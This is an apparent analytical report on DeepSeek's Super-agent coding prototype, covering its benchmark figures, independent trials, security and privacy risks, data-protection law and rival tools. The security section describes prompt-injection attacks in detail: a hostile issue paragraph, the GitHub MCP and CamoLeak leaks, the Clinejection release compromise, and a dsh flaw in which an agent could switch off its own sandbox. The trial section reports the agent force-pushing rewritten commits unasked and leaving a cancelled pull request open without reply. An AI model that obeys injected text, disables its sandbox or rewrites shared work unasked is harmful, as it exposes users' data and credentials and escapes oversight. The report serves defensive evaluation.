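Repeating the experiment doesn't show how the two systems would compare under a different workload, though. Suppose four requests arrive at the same moment and each takes five minutes. A single session that handles them in turn finishes them after 5, 10, 15 and 20 minutes, while four workers finish them all after about five. If the requests arrive ten minutes apart instead, both systems finish each one in five minutes. So the four workers can finish the whole batch four times as fast or no faster, depending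 only on how far apart the requests arrive.

At about 12 minutes each, the twenty tasks in DeepSeek's figures would keep a single session busy for four hours. For nearly all of them to finish within half an hour of being requested, either the requests must have been spread over several hours or the session must have spent far less than 12 minutes on each.

The second possibility would be awkward for DeepSeek. It would mean that a worker takes longer per task than an ordinary session, perhaps because each new worker has to read code that a long-running session has already read. A single session might then be faster on days with few requests. A team can estimate which case applies to it by counting how many requests usually overlap in its chat.

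### Whether the single session was a fair baseline

The single session had a subagent tool, but the model did not use it in any of the five runs. 钱 and colleagues describe the session's prompt as neutral, so it presumably neither encouraged nor discouraged delegation. In practice, the experiment compared one session doing all the work with several sessions sharing it.

This is a reasonable test of how an agent behaves when it has a subagent tool but no advice on using it. The agent didn't use the tool, which supports DeepSeek's decision to have the system divide the work rather than rely on the model to do it.

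It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the architecture. A user could add one sentence to the single session's prompt, such as "Give each new request to a subagent and stay available for messages." Under the design article's definition, that would already be a two-layer system. The missing comparison is therefore between this minimal Super-agent and the full one.

钱 and colleagues report no run in which the single session was told to delegate to subagents. If such a session finished 95% of its tasks within 17 minutes, a team could get most of the speedup by adding a sentence to the prompt. If it still took 27 minutes, subscriptions, batching and the other parts of the design would account for most of the speedup. For a fair test, the subagents would have to run in the background, because a main session that waits for each one to finish before starting the next gains no speed from them.

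Another useful baseline would be a developer with several sessions open, which is the practice DeepSeek wants to replace. In the example with four simultaneous requests, a developer with four windows could also finish everything in a little over five minutes. The Super-agent's main advantage over that developer would be the effort it saves, which a comparison with a single session can't show.

DeepSeek acknowledges that a design with many sessions uses more tokens, as 字母榜 reports, but 钱 and colleagues don't give the single session's token total. Without it, a team can't tell whether finishing faster cost 20% more or three times as much.

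### The 37% rise in cached tokens

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and attribute the change in results to that part. When DeepSeek removed subscriptions, the router made about 30% more decisions and the system read 37% more cached tokens (31.77 million, up from 23.23 million).

Token use rose by 8.54 million in the version without subscriptions, so subscriptions save that many tokens. Compared with that version, they cut cached reads by 27% and router decisions by about 23%. 钱 and colleagues get this backwards when they introduce the numbers by saying that the gain in efficiency has a drawback. 李 correctly attributes the rise to the removal of subscriptions.

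李 also writes that the whole system uses more tokens to gain time and stability. That agrees with DeepSeek's statement, but the 37% figure doesn't measure the extra tokens. Measuring them requires comparing a Super-agent's total with the single session's.

The token counts look enormous because each call an agent makes to the model includes the session's conversation so far. A session that makes 100 calls with a context of 50,000 tokens therefore sends the model about five million tokens, but only 50,000 of them aren't repeats. When a call begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its stored calculations for that text, and it counts those tokens as cached.

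This may also explain why token use rose somewhat more than the number of decisions. Each extra decision requires another read of the router's context and adds a few lines that all later calls must read too.

Providers usually charge much less for cached tokens than for new ones, so 37% more cached reads doesn't mean a 37% higher bill. If cached reads made up 40% of the bill and nothing else changed, removing subscriptions would raise the total by about 15% (0.40 × 0.37). The real share depends on the model's prices and on how much the workers write. Subscriptions look like a clear improvement because they save both tokens and router decisions, and their only obvious drawback is that a worker sometimes receives a message it doesn't need.

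### What the batching result means for someone waiting

Batching reduced the router's average model time per decision, which is the length of a call divided by the number of messages in it, from 6.4 to 1.6 seconds. A call with several messages can hardly be quicker than a call with one, so the batches behind the lower figure must have contained at least four messages (6.4 ÷ 1.6). A call with four messages would have taken 6.4 seconds, the same as before, and a call with eight would have taken 12.8 seconds.

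Someone whose message is in that batch of eight waits the full 12.8 seconds, plus any time left in the previous call. Batching therefore lets the router handle more messages, but it doesn't answer any single message in 1.6 seconds. It helps when many messages arrive at once. Handling 20 messages one at a time takes 128 seconds, while handling them at an average of 1.6 seconds each takes 32.

Cutting 4.8 seconds from one decision shortens a typical 12.4-minute task by about 0.6%, so batching can't explain much of the difference in completion times unless a long queue formed in front of the router. Batching is useful because it lets DeepSeek manage with a single router.

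The result would also be more useful with an error rate beside it, since a router may make more mistakes with larger batches.

### Fast scheduling and good work

According to 钱 and colleagues, DeepSeek itself acknowledges that the experiment didn't assess real coding quality. 李 adds that the results are preliminary and come from a synthetic workload in a simplified environment. 李 takes them to show that it is feasible for the system to take over scheduling sessions. That is a fair summary, but the results don't show that a Super-agent is good at difficult programming.

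A real repository would add problems that affect both speed and quality. Tests fail for reasons unrelated to the change, two pull requests touch the same function, and a vague request needs a decision from someone who is away. A simulation can include only the problems its designers thought of.

Faster scheduling may barely speed up an agent's work, as another measurement from 2026 illustrates. In August, the Swarms team, which develops software for running many agents, published a paper on GraphWorkflow, a system that prepares a fixed plan of agent tasks once and then runs it repeatedly. 虎嗅网 reports a speed-up of up to 62.5% over LangGraph, a competing framework, on plans with 10, 50 and 200 steps. But the steps could be empty, with no model call, while a real call takes from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds. If scheduling takes 8 milliseconds and the model call takes 2 seconds,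 cutting scheduling time by 62.5% shortens the step by only about 0.25%.

DeepSeek's experiment is more informative than that, because it measured how long whole tasks took and evidently included real model calls. But a worker that stops after a superficial fix finishes sooner than one that also writes a proper test, so without a check of the code, the superficial fix looks better.

Missed requests can distort them in a similar way. Suppose a system overlooks 2 of 20 requests and finishes the other 18 within 15 minutes. If the researchers count only the tasks it started, the 95th percentile completion time is at most 15 minutes. If they count all 20 requests, only 90% ever finish, so there is no finite 95th percentile. In 雷峰网's first test, the public prototype silently skipped all five requests.

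Any assessment should also count false alarms. About 280 of the 300 simulated messages weren't requests for work, so an agent that mistook 2% of those for requests would start five or six unnecessary tasks in addition to the 20 real ones.

### Measuring the attention it saves

Completion time is a poor measure of the design's main goal, which is to save human attention. A developer who does other work while waiting may not care whether a fix arrives after 15 minutes or 30, but will care whether it takes 5 minutes or 25 to review. The simulated workplace also has no human developers whose time could be measured.

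A team with its own repository could run a better test. It could alternate between its usual way of working and the Super-agent week by week, for long enough that one unusually busy week doesn't decide the result. These are the measurements that matter most:

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Does it save attention? | Minutes people spend on requests, answers, corrections and reviews |
| Is the code good? | Pull requests merged, and how many of them people revert or repair within a month |
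| Does it miss work? | Requests and bug reports that led to no task, counted by a person who reads the whole chat |
| Does it disturb people? | Messages and pull requests that nobody wanted |
| What does it cost? | All tokens, including those for discarded attempts |
| Is the architecture responsible? | The same results for a single session told to delegate |

People should record their time while they work, because an estimate at the end of the week will probably leave out the short interruptions that the design is meant to remove. It would also help if reviewers didn't know which system produced a pull request, although the account name and the style of the description may reveal it.

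The team can then combine attention and quality in one figure, the number of lasting changes per hour of human time. Suppose it merges 20 changes in an ordinary week and spends 10 hours on them, or two per hour. With the Super-agent, it merges 30 and spends 12 hours, or 2.5 per hour, an apparent gain of 25%. But if developers later revert six of those 30 and none of the original 20, the Super-agent's figure drops to two per hour, the same as in the ordinary week, and that excludes the time spent on the reverts.

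## Running the prototype in an independent trial

At least two Chinese outlets have installed the public prototype, given it work and published the results. 雷峰网 ran the more systematic test. Its report appeared first under the name AI科技评论 on 11 November 2026 and then on 雷峰网's own site on 1 December, so the two publications describe one trial. AI信息Gap published a tutorial that includes several tasks and describes the installation in full.

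雷峰网 tested two of the four open questions listed in the design article: how people can step in at any moment once the system hides the sessions from them, and how to handle security and privacy. It did not test the other two, which concern splitting the router and drawing boundaries between several instances, because the prototype has only one router and one instance.

### Installing it

AI信息Gap let dsh do most of the installation. Once the agent's GitHub account is ready, a user goes through these steps:

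1. Download the prototype's code and add its folder to dsh as a workspace.
2. Open a new session and ask dsh to read the file SETUP.md and install the prototype. dsh also installs the programs it depends on, such as GitHub's command-line tool.
3. Answer dsh's questions about Feishu, allowed accounts and merging. Most are multiple choice, and AI信息Gap took the recommended answer each time.
4. Run the command "gh-agent auth login" in a separate terminal and log in with the agent's account, not a personal one.
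5. Open the web panel, which uses port 3082 by default.

This took about ten minutes. dsh also set up an hourly check that restarts the prototype if it has crashed, so a crash just after a check can leave the agent offline for nearly an hour. The check works only while dsh is running, and after restarting the computer, the user has to run a start script by hand. The prototype therefore falls short of the agent in the design article, which is always online and recovers by itself.

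For its test, 雷峰网 used dsh 0.2.1-rc.3, the version DeepSeek specifies for the prototype. It used the only version of the prototype's code in the public repository, uploaded 24 minutes before the design article came out. The workers ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the router on the lighter V4.1-Flash, in line with the article's advice to save the strongest model for the workers.

The repository, kitchen-order, was a small private ordering system for a restaurant, with six modules, 12 tests and no outside dependencies. The testers planted several bugs in it. They kept their acceptance tests outside the repository so that the workers couldn't read them and write code just to pass them.

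### Five small bugs

The first task was to fix five bugs at once. Order totals had rounding errors, stock could fall below zero, dishes came out in reverse order, receipt times lacked leading zeros, and the dish search was case-sensitive. Each bug was in a single file. 雷峰网 mentioned the agent in a separate GitHub issue for each bug, but the prototype skipped all five because of the timing fault in how it checks GitHub.

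The testers then mentioned the agent again in a comment under each issue. The first acknowledgements appeared about 83 seconds later, and most of that time was spent waiting for the prototype's next check of GitHub. The panel soon showed five workers running at once. The default limit is three, so the testers had presumably raised it.

The last reply that a change was ready to merge came 3 minutes and 38 seconds after the last comment, which leaves a little over two minutes for the repairs. Half the tasks in DeepSeek's own simulation took more than 12.4 minutes, according to 李, so these repairs were probably much smaller jobs.

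All five pull requests passed the acceptance tests and broke no existing tests. Each changed only the faulty file and its test file, and every reply went to the right issue without duplicates. But bugs confined to single files are the easiest case for separate workers, because no worker has to coordinate a change that affects another's code.

AI信息Gap's first task was similar. The author had planted a bug in a note-taking app that made the preview treat a single tilde as a strikethrough mark, so part of a range such as "10~20%" appeared crossed out. The agent noticed the request within about a minute, changed one line and added a test. It also wrote a script that took screenshots in Chrome before and after the fix.

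The screenshots didn't load in the pull request because the image links didn't work in a private repository. The agent didn't catch the mistake, so the author pointed it out in a one-sentence comment, without mentioning the agent. The agent resumed work a minute later and replaced the images within another three minutes.

### Changing and stopping a task

雷峰网 then tried four kinds of intervention: changing a request, cancelling it, pushing a commit to the agent's branch, and making a vague request.

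The agent handled the changed request and left the tester's commit intact on the branch. But it mistook the comment about the change of plan for a code review, and a rule in the prototype requires it to credit reviewers as co-authors. The testers hadn't asked it to, but it rewrote its existing commits to add the credit and replaced the branch on GitHub with the new version (a force push).

A force push can delete a colleague's work. Nothing was lost in this case. The branch held only the agent's own commits, and the agent used a protected form of the command, which is meant to fail if somebody else has changed the branch in the meantime. But if a developer had already downloaded the branch, their copy would no longer have matched it. Teams whose developers work on the agent's branches should tell the agent to add new commits instead of rewriting old ones.

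When the testers cancelled a task in progress, the agent stopped within 35 seconds. Another cancellation came after the agent had delivered the work. The agent closed the task but left the pull request open and didn't reply. Someone who saw only the cancellation might assume the change was gone, while a colleague could still merge the pull request.

AI信息Gap found two more ways to stop work from the panel. Each task has its own stop button, and a general pause button keeps new tasks from starting. Pausing doesn't interrupt tasks that are already running, so in an emergency someone has to stop each of those as well.

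AI信息Gap also stopped a task and then reposted the same issue word for word. The agent declined it on the grounds that the user had just cancelled an identical request. This is useful protection against repeated messages, but a developer who does want the work should probably say so in the new issue.

The agent asked no questions about the vague request, which surprised 雷峰网 most. The testers had expected it to stop and check with them because of its written instructions. In the prototype's philosophy document, it has instructions to ask one specific question at a time. In its prompt, it has instructions not to treat a subjective comment about looks as permission to pick a visual style, and to stop if nobody has settled the direction.

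The same thing happened with AI信息Gap's request for a whole account system, although in that trial the agent declined to act on a complaint about ugly colours that wasn't addressed to it. The agent may be cautious when deciding whether to accept a task, but much less so once someone has asked it directly. Two trials are too few to settle this, but until someone tests it properly, a direct request should include the important decisions.

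### Where the problems come from

Some of these problems will disappear with a patch, and others are how the prototype is supposed to work.

| Problem | Where it comes from | What a team can do |
|---|---|---|
| The prototype skips new issues | Bug in the code that checks GitHub | Install a user's patch, or mention the agent again |
| No reply after a cancellation | Design: the documentation doesn't promise one | Check the task's status in the panel |
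| A pull request stays open after a late cancellation | Probably design: stopping a task doesn't undo its results | Close the pull request by hand |
| The agent rewrites its branch | A built-in rule, which the model applied to the wrong kind of comment | Change the rule |
| No question about a vague request | The model didn't follow its instructions | Put the important choices in the request |
| New issues go unnoticed just after a user switches on a source | Design: the setting takes effect at the next check | Wait a minute before posting |

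None of these problems seems to come from the testers' configuration. The missing question is the hardest to fix, because the right instruction is already there. DeepSeek could reword it or use a different model, but a team would have to repeat the test to see whether that helped.

雷峰网 also found clear gaps in the control of security permissions. The testers' carelessness is probably not the cause, since they had kept the agent in separate accounts. DeepSeek lists security and privacy among its open questions, so at least part of the problem probably lies in the design and won't be solved by correcting the code.

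Other users have confirmed the bug with skipped issues, reproducing it on 2 and 5 November. The patch offered on 3 November includes a test to keep the bug from returning, and the user who reported the bug on the day of release put a separate fix in a personal copy of the code. 雷峰网's text dates from 11 November or earlier, so DeepSeek may have responded since. Anyone who downloads the prototype should check whether the official version includes a fix.

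### What 3.99 yuan paid for

The model calls in 雷峰网's trial cost 3.99 yuan, a little over half a US dollar. That is 0.80 yuan for each of the five bug fixes, but the fixes cost less than that on average if the total also covers the interventions and the security tests. Counting each of the four kinds of intervention as one more task lowers the average to about 0.44 yuan per task.

AI信息Gap paid only 0.04 yuan for a smaller job, a one-line typo fix, and attributes the low price to V4.1-Flash. That model costs 1 yuan per million new input tokens, 4 yuan per million output tokens, and 0.02 yuan per million input tokens read from the cache. At those rates, 0.04 yuan buys two million cached tokens but only 10,000 output tokens, and the 8.54 million cached tokens that subscriptions saved in DeepSeek's experiment would cost about 0.17 yuan.

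AI信息Gap ran its trial in off-peak hours, so a team that works during the day may pay more. The trial also used a small app. In a large codebase, a worker has to read far more before making a change.

Neither sum includes the cost of people's time. At a hypothetical rate of 200 yuan an hour, 3.99 yuan pays for 72 seconds of a developer's work. The three minutes the testers spent waiting for an answer to the skipped issues would have cost more than all the model calls. The testers also had to write the acceptance tests, search the source code for the fault and post the second round of comments. Reviewing and merging five pull requests would take longer still, and the computer has to stay on throughout.

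So whether to use the prototype on small bugs depends on how much time people spend checking that it has noticed their requests and done the right thing, and model prices hardly matter.

### What one small trial can show

A small trial is good at finding faults. 雷峰网 started investigating after a single batch of issues was lost, and the exact cause was visible in the source code. More trials wouldn't make that finding much more certain. But the five skipped issues count as one failure because they share a cause.

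The same trial is much weaker evidence of how often the agent succeeds. It fixed all five bugs correctly, but an agent that could fix only 55% of such bugs would still fix all five about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The testers also chose bugs with clear descriptions and known answers, so the success rate on an ordinary list of bugs could be lower.

A team could run a larger trial on bugs it has already fixed. It would restore the code from before each fix, post the original report as an issue, and use the developers' own tests as hidden acceptance tests. It would leave the later history out of the restored copy so that a worker couldn't look up the fix. The trial would ideally include a few vague reports and some pairs of bugs that affect the same file, since 雷峰网's five fixes didn't cover either. At no more than 0.80 yuan each, 30 bugs of similar size would cost up to about 24 yuan in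 model calls. Preparing them would probably take a developer a day or more.

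## Checking the security and privacy risks of reading team chats

An agent that reads chats and GitHub all day is especially exposed to prompt injection, because anything it reads may contain hidden instructions.

Suppose a stranger posts an issue on a public repository saying that the export crashes on large files. The bug is real, but the issue's last paragraph asks whoever fixes it to also make a change that would help the stranger. Later, an allowed user mentions the agent and asks it to fix the issue. The host checks the user's account and accepts the request. A worker must read the issue to fix the bug, so the stranger's paragraph enters its context along with the user's request.

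The permission check is now over, and the worker has a full set of tools. If it treats the paragraph as part of the job, it also makes the second change, without exceeding its permissions.

Host enforcement still keeps the issue's text from adding the stranger to the list or switching the agent to auto mode. But what a worker can do once a task starts depends on the accounts it runs under. *DeepSeek показала ИИ-диспетчера* (2026), from the Russian security site SecurityLab, cites the public prototype's documentation as saying that workers run commands as the operating system's user without asking for approval. Each task has its own folder, and the prototype blocks certain commands, but DeepSeek doesn't consider either a full security boundary.

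An attacker can also try more than once. If each malicious issue has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634). On a private repository, the attacker has to get the malicious text in some other way, such as through a customer's email or an error log that a developer pastes into the chat.

A prompt injection may even come from a supplier. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud sent agents prompts asking for local data and operating instructions as part of its measures against abuse. The company says it will stop.

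DeepSeek's models can be misled by such text. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, but that the model could still follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. This is worrying for a system whose workers may run for a long time unobserved. The result doesn't show how often attacks on the prototype would succeed, because the prototype has its own prompts and tools.

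### Cases in other coding tools

In May 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs published *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a demonstration very close to the example above. A user with a public and a private repository asked an agent to look at the issues in the public one. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and used GitHub's official connector for AI tools. The researchers had planted an issue there that led the agent to read the private repository and publish details from it, including the user's salary, in a public pull request. Invariant Labs argued that GitHub couldn't solve this by patching the connector alone, and recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session.

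Legit Security, another security firm, described a related weakness in GitHub's Copilot Chat in *CamoLeak* (2025). A pull request can contain hidden comments that the assistant still reads. The researchers used one to make the assistant leak secrets from the private code of the person who had asked it for help. The assistant had that person's access rights, so the attacker didn't need access to the code. GitHub closed the leak in August 2025 by turning off images in Copilot Chat, because the data had left through image requests.

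Both were researchers' demonstrations, but a case at Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, ended in a real attack. Cline used an AI bot to sort new GitHub issues, which anyone could post. In February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan showed in *Clinejection* that the wording of an issue could steer the bot and give an attacker a way to reach the credentials for publishing Cline's releases. Cline removed the bot but left a publishing token active. Eight days later, somebody used a stolen token to publish a version that installed another agent on users' computers. The version stayed online for about eight hours before Cline withdrew it, revoked the token and changed how it authenticates releases.

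The Cline case is the most useful warning for a team considering auto mode, because the bot read new issues automatically, including the malicious one. DeepSeek's prototype likewise reads messages that aren't addressed to it, from any source of them that a team switches on. The harm a malicious message could do would depend on which credentials a worker could reach.

### A flaw in dsh

dsh, the software underneath the prototype, has also had a serious flaw. It runs an agent's commands in a sandbox meant to stop the agent from writing files outside its workspace. According to The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026), an agent could turn that sandbox off with a single command and would then get no approval prompts. An attacker only needed to get the agent to read text that led it to run the command.

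OX Research, the firm that reported the flaw, gave two sessions the same command to write outside the workspace. The command succeeded in the session that had turned off its sandbox and failed in the other. VulnCheck, which registered the flaw as CVE-2026-82533, rated it 9.4 out of 10. DeepSeek fixed it on 27 August, two months before the prototype came out, and the prototype requires a dsh version newer than the first fixed release.

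The flaw still shows where host enforcement can fail. dsh correctly kept the sandbox setting outside the model, but the agent could reach the interface that changes it. If the prototype's web panel runs on the same machine as the workers, a team should test whether a worker can reach it and change a setting. If so, text in an issue could steer a worker into widening the agent's permissions.

Outsiders could exploit what appears to be the same weakness if dsh's interface is exposed to the internet. 凤凰网科技's *突发！DeepSeek Harness被曝存在极危漏洞* (2026) relayed a warning from the Chinese security company QiAnXin, which rated the flaw 9.8 and had seen no attacks by 25 August. A developer might expose the interface by forwarding a port to use it from home, and a company VPN is a safer way to connect.

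### The credentials a worker can reach

The agent's GitHub account is the most obvious target. With write access, a steered worker can push branches, comment and open pull requests. It can also read every private repository the account can access. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, this access allowed an issue in one repository to expose the contents of another. The prototype serves only one repository, so its account doesn't need access to any others.

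If the agent runs on a developer's machine under their own user account, its commands can normally read whatever the developer can, which may include server login keys, cloud passwords and files from unrelated projects. dsh's file sandbox wasn't designed to prevent this. The Hacker News reports that, according to DeepSeek's reference for the affected release, the default setting restricts neither reading nor network access. Running the agent under a separate user account, as in 雷峰网's trial, should keep it from reading other users' private files but may not restrict its network access.

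The risk from test systems is easier to overlook. When the agent submits a change, GitHub can automatically run the project's tests, sometimes with access to secrets such as passwords for a database or a cloud service. GitHub normally withholds these secrets from tests on a stranger's copy of the repository. But the agent pushes its branches to the repository itself, so its code may run with the secrets before anyone has read it. A team can restrict the secrets to the main branch, or to jobs that a person has to approve. It should also keep the agent from editing the files that define the tests.

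### Narrow permissions, isolation and human merging

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage that failure could do. Better models and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but companies now give agents more access. Anthropic routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, access it would have refused a year earlier.

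Most of the protection available to a team using the prototype limits the damage. The three main measures work at different points.

| Measure | What it limits | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| An account with access to one repository and no administrator rights | The code and settings the agent can read or change | A harmful change within that repository |
| A separate machine or virtual machine with few outgoing connections | Theft of developers' files and access to internal systems | A harmful change in a pull request |
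| A person merges every change | What enters the main version | Harm from commands and tests that ran before the review |

Human merging comes last, so it can't prevent harm that happens earlier. If a worker has already sent a password to a stranger, rejecting its pull request doesn't get the password back. SecurityLab reports that, by default, the prototype's instructions allow automatic merging only for changes under 200 lines that have the necessary approvals. The limit makes changes easier to review, but a harmful change may be only one line long.

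Requiring a person to approve every command would allow earlier intervention, but people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of them and calls the resulting loss of attention approval fatigue. The figure doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes, since most of the commands may have been harmless. Constant prompts would also defeat the purpose of a Super-agent.

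*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft moved control of an agent that looks after cloud services from the model to the software around it, because human review limited the agent's autonomy and permanent credentials increased the risk. For a coding agent, this could mean a virtual machine that can reach only GitHub and the model provider, with a password that expires after each task. Isolation takes work to maintain, because a worker that needs a new package or a test database will fail until someone allows the connection.

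### Which chat messages the agent reads

Reading team chats also creates a privacy problem, even if nobody attacks the agent and it never makes a mistake. To find unaddressed bug reports, the model has to read the whole chat, which may mention sick days, complaints about colleagues or a customer's phone number.

Once a team switches on a source, the agent in the prototype's default mode reads messages that aren't addressed to it, though it doesn't act on them. If a team observes in this mode for a month before choosing auto mode, the agent monitors the chat throughout that month, and people in the chat should know this before it begins.

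Even in a group set to explicit requests only, the model may receive other people's messages. In the design article's scheme, as 李 describes it, the model receives neighbouring messages along with the request. If a developer mentions the agent just after a colleague writes about a medical appointment, the model could receive the colleague's message too. A team can check this in the prototype by putting a harmless code word in one message, mentioning the agent in the next, and searching the session's log for the word.

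Feishu itself can limit which group messages the agent receives. An administrator can let an app receive all messages in a group or only those that mention it. The narrower permission is better for a team that only wants explicit requests, but the agent then can't pick up bug reports that don't mention it.

The messages can end up in several places:

- **The session log:** dsh records everything the model receives, including any neighbouring messages.
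- **The prototype's own database and panel:** these hold incoming events, tasks and the reasons for accepting or ignoring a message.
- **The model provider:** in 雷峰网's trial, the router and workers used DeepSeek models, but a team can choose a different provider or run an open model on its own servers.
- **GitHub:** a worker may quote the chat in a pull request to explain a change. If the repository is public, so is the quotation.

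The logs need as much protection as the chat itself. VulnCheck warned in its advisory on the older dsh flaw that anyone who could reach the interface could download all stored conversations without a key. Someone who had never joined the chat could have read its messages by downloading them.

### What Chinese and European law require

A chat message linked to a name is personal data under both Chinese and European law, even if it is only about software. The employer decides why and how the agent reads the message, so the employer has to justify the processing, even when it uses free software or an outside model provider.

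Article 13 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lists the permitted grounds for processing personal information. One covers human resources management that is necessary under lawfully adopted workplace rules and collective contracts, but finding bugs is hard to present as human resources management. The law also has no general ground for a company's legitimate interests, so an employer will probably need consent to monitor a whole chat. Employees must give that consent voluntarily and be able to withdraw it. Honoring one person's withdrawal is difficult when a system reads everything in a group, so a separate group for bug reports is more practical than the team's main chat.

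The law also limits collection to the minimum necessary for the purpose (Article 6). The employer must tell people beforehand who will process their data, why, how and for how long (Article 17). If a model provider processes messages on the employer's behalf, the two must agree on the terms, and the employer must supervise the provider (Article 21). The employer must also carry out an impact assessment before such an arrangement begins and keep the assessment for at least three years (Articles 55 and 56).

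A Chinese team that uses a foreign model has to meet further conditions for sending data abroad. In 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China exempted many smaller transfers from the official security assessment and standard contract. The exemption normally applies if a company has sent non-sensitive data about fewer than 100,000 people abroad since the start of the year. Exempt companies must still inform people and assess the impact.

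In the European Union, Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows employers to process personal data for legitimate interests. The employer has to show that reading the messages is necessary and that employees' interests don't outweigh its own. In its guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers consent a problematic basis at work because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely.

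This makes it hard to justify reading the main team chat if a bug group would work nearly as well. Employees also have the right to information about the processing and to object to it (Articles 13, 14 and 21). The employer needs a contract with any provider that processes messages for it (Article 28).

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk. European regulators' guidelines list systematic monitoring and data about employees as signs of high risk, and two signs are usually enough to require an assessment. National employment law can add duties. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, even if the employer only wants to find bugs.

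The choice of provider matters especially for European teams because the European Commission hasn't recognised China's data protection as equivalent to the EU's. An employer that sends chats to DeepSeek's servers in China would need another legal safeguard, usually standard contractual clauses, and would have to check whether Chinese authorities' powers undermine that safeguard. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's consumer app to Apple and Google as unlawful because it transfers user data to China. That report doesn't cover dsh, but a team using DeepSeek's own service would face much the same objection. Running the model on servers in the EU avoids that transfer.

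Both laws also give people a right to have data deleted in certain cases, but dsh can only add to its log, not rewrite it. Deleting one message may therefore require deleting a whole session's log, including the evidence a reviewer would need to understand a faulty change. With a fixed retention period, such as 90 days, the team wouldn't have to decide separately when to delete most messages. It would have to apply the same period to the prototype's database and any backups.

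### Documented and inferred risks

Some of these risks follow from DeepSeek's own descriptions or from published tests, and others from how similar systems have failed.

| Risk | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Workers run commands without approval | Documented for the public prototype |
| Task folders and blocked commands don't contain a worker | Documented for the public prototype |
| The agent assesses unaddressed messages in its default mode | Documented for the public prototype, once someone switches on the source |
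| Text leads an agent to turn off its file sandbox | Documented for older versions of dsh; fixed in August 2026 |
| Outsiders download stored conversations | Documented for older versions of dsh with an exposed interface |
| A stranger's issue makes a worker leak private data | Inferred from Invariant Labs' demonstration and the Copilot Chat case |
| A steered worker exposes release credentials | Inferred from the Cline case |
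| A steered worker changes the agent's permissions in the panel | Inferred from the dsh flaw |
| Neighbouring chat messages reach the model | Inferred from the design article |
| A private chat message appears in a public pull request | Inferred from how the system links chats and GitHub |

Prompt injection is probably the most serious risk in the table, even though it is inferred, because it has affected several tools built on different models and the prototype's workers have the access such an attack requires.

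### Checklist for connecting a chat

A team that can't yet tick every item can still use the prototype with a private test repository and leave Feishu disconnected.

- **Need:** Explicit requests on GitHub wouldn't be enough, and someone can say what the chat adds.
- **Group:** The agent joins a group for bug reports, without customers or private conversation.
- **Messages:** Feishu sends only mentions, unless the team has decided that it needs unaddressed reports.
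- **Notice:** Everyone in the group knows what the agent reads, where the text goes and how long it stays there. New members learn this when they join.
- **Law:** The person responsible for data protection has approved the legal ground, the impact assessment and the provider's contract. The works council has agreed where the law requires it.
- **GitHub:** The agent has its own account with access to one repository, and a person merges its changes.
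- **Machine:** Workers run on a separate machine without personal files or production passwords, and can reach only the services they need.
- **Tests:** Code from the agent's branches can't use valuable secrets before a person has reviewed it.
- **Interfaces:** Neither dsh nor the panel is reachable from the internet, and a worker can't change its own settings.
- **Trial:** The team has put a harmless misleading instruction in a test issue, asked the agent to fix that issue, and read the log to see what the worker did.
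- **Emergency:** Someone knows how to stop running tasks, revoke the agent's credentials and delete its logs.

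## Comparing it with Claude Code and other agents

Much of the English-language press followed Debby Wu's Bloomberg report in treating DeepSeek's release as an answer to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Ben Jiang of the South China Morning Post described the release as part of a race with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin, Jiang also reported that it was meant to spare people from coordinating several agents. *DeepSeek wants to steal Claude Code and Codex’s lunch* (Pal, 2026) added OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as a second target.

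The comparison with Claude Code predates the prototype: on 13 August, the day dsh came out, The Star's *DeepSeek publicises efforts to challenge Anthropic’s Claude Code* (2026) described the Harness team's job as helping to develop agents that could take on Claude Code. Сизов (2026) reports in *DeepSeek випускає покращений агент кодування з метою конкуренції з Anthropic*, a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's November report, that DeepSeek raised about 100 billion yuan (15 billion dollars) in its latest funding round to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

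DeepSeek doesn't mention any rivals on its own page for dsh, which is written for developers who build agent harnesses. The press has good grounds for saying that DeepSeek wants some of Anthropic's business, but DeepSeek calls the Super-agent code a research prototype, so it won't win that business with this code.

### What Claude Code offers in late 2026

DeepSeek contrasts its design with agents that wait in a window for a prompt. That describes only part of today's Claude Code. Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs*, in a version from 22 November, lists several ways to start work from elsewhere:

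- **GitHub:** people can mention Claude in an issue or comment, and it can turn issues into pull requests. On Team and Enterprise plans, it can also review each pull request and comment on the faulty lines.
- **Slack:** a product called Claude Tag brings Claude into a team's channels. With an earlier Slack connection, a user could already mention Claude with a bug report and get a pull request back.
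- **Scheduled tasks:** these run in the cloud at set times, after a call from another program, or after an event on GitHub.
- **Channels:** these forward chat messages, test results and alerts into a session that is already running.

According to Anthropic's *Overview*, Claude Code's cloud tasks run on machines that Anthropic manages, so they continue when the user's computer is off. If a team installs the public prototype on a laptop, its tasks stop when the laptop is off.

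Claude Code also offers several ways to run multiple agents. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* distinguishes them mainly by who coordinates the work. With subagents, one session delegates side tasks and gets back summaries. In agent view, the user hands independent tasks to background sessions and sees on one screen which ones need an answer. In an agent team, a lead session divides a project among other sessions, which can message each other. For very large jobs, such as changing 500 files, Claude can write a script that runs many subagents and checks their findings against each other.

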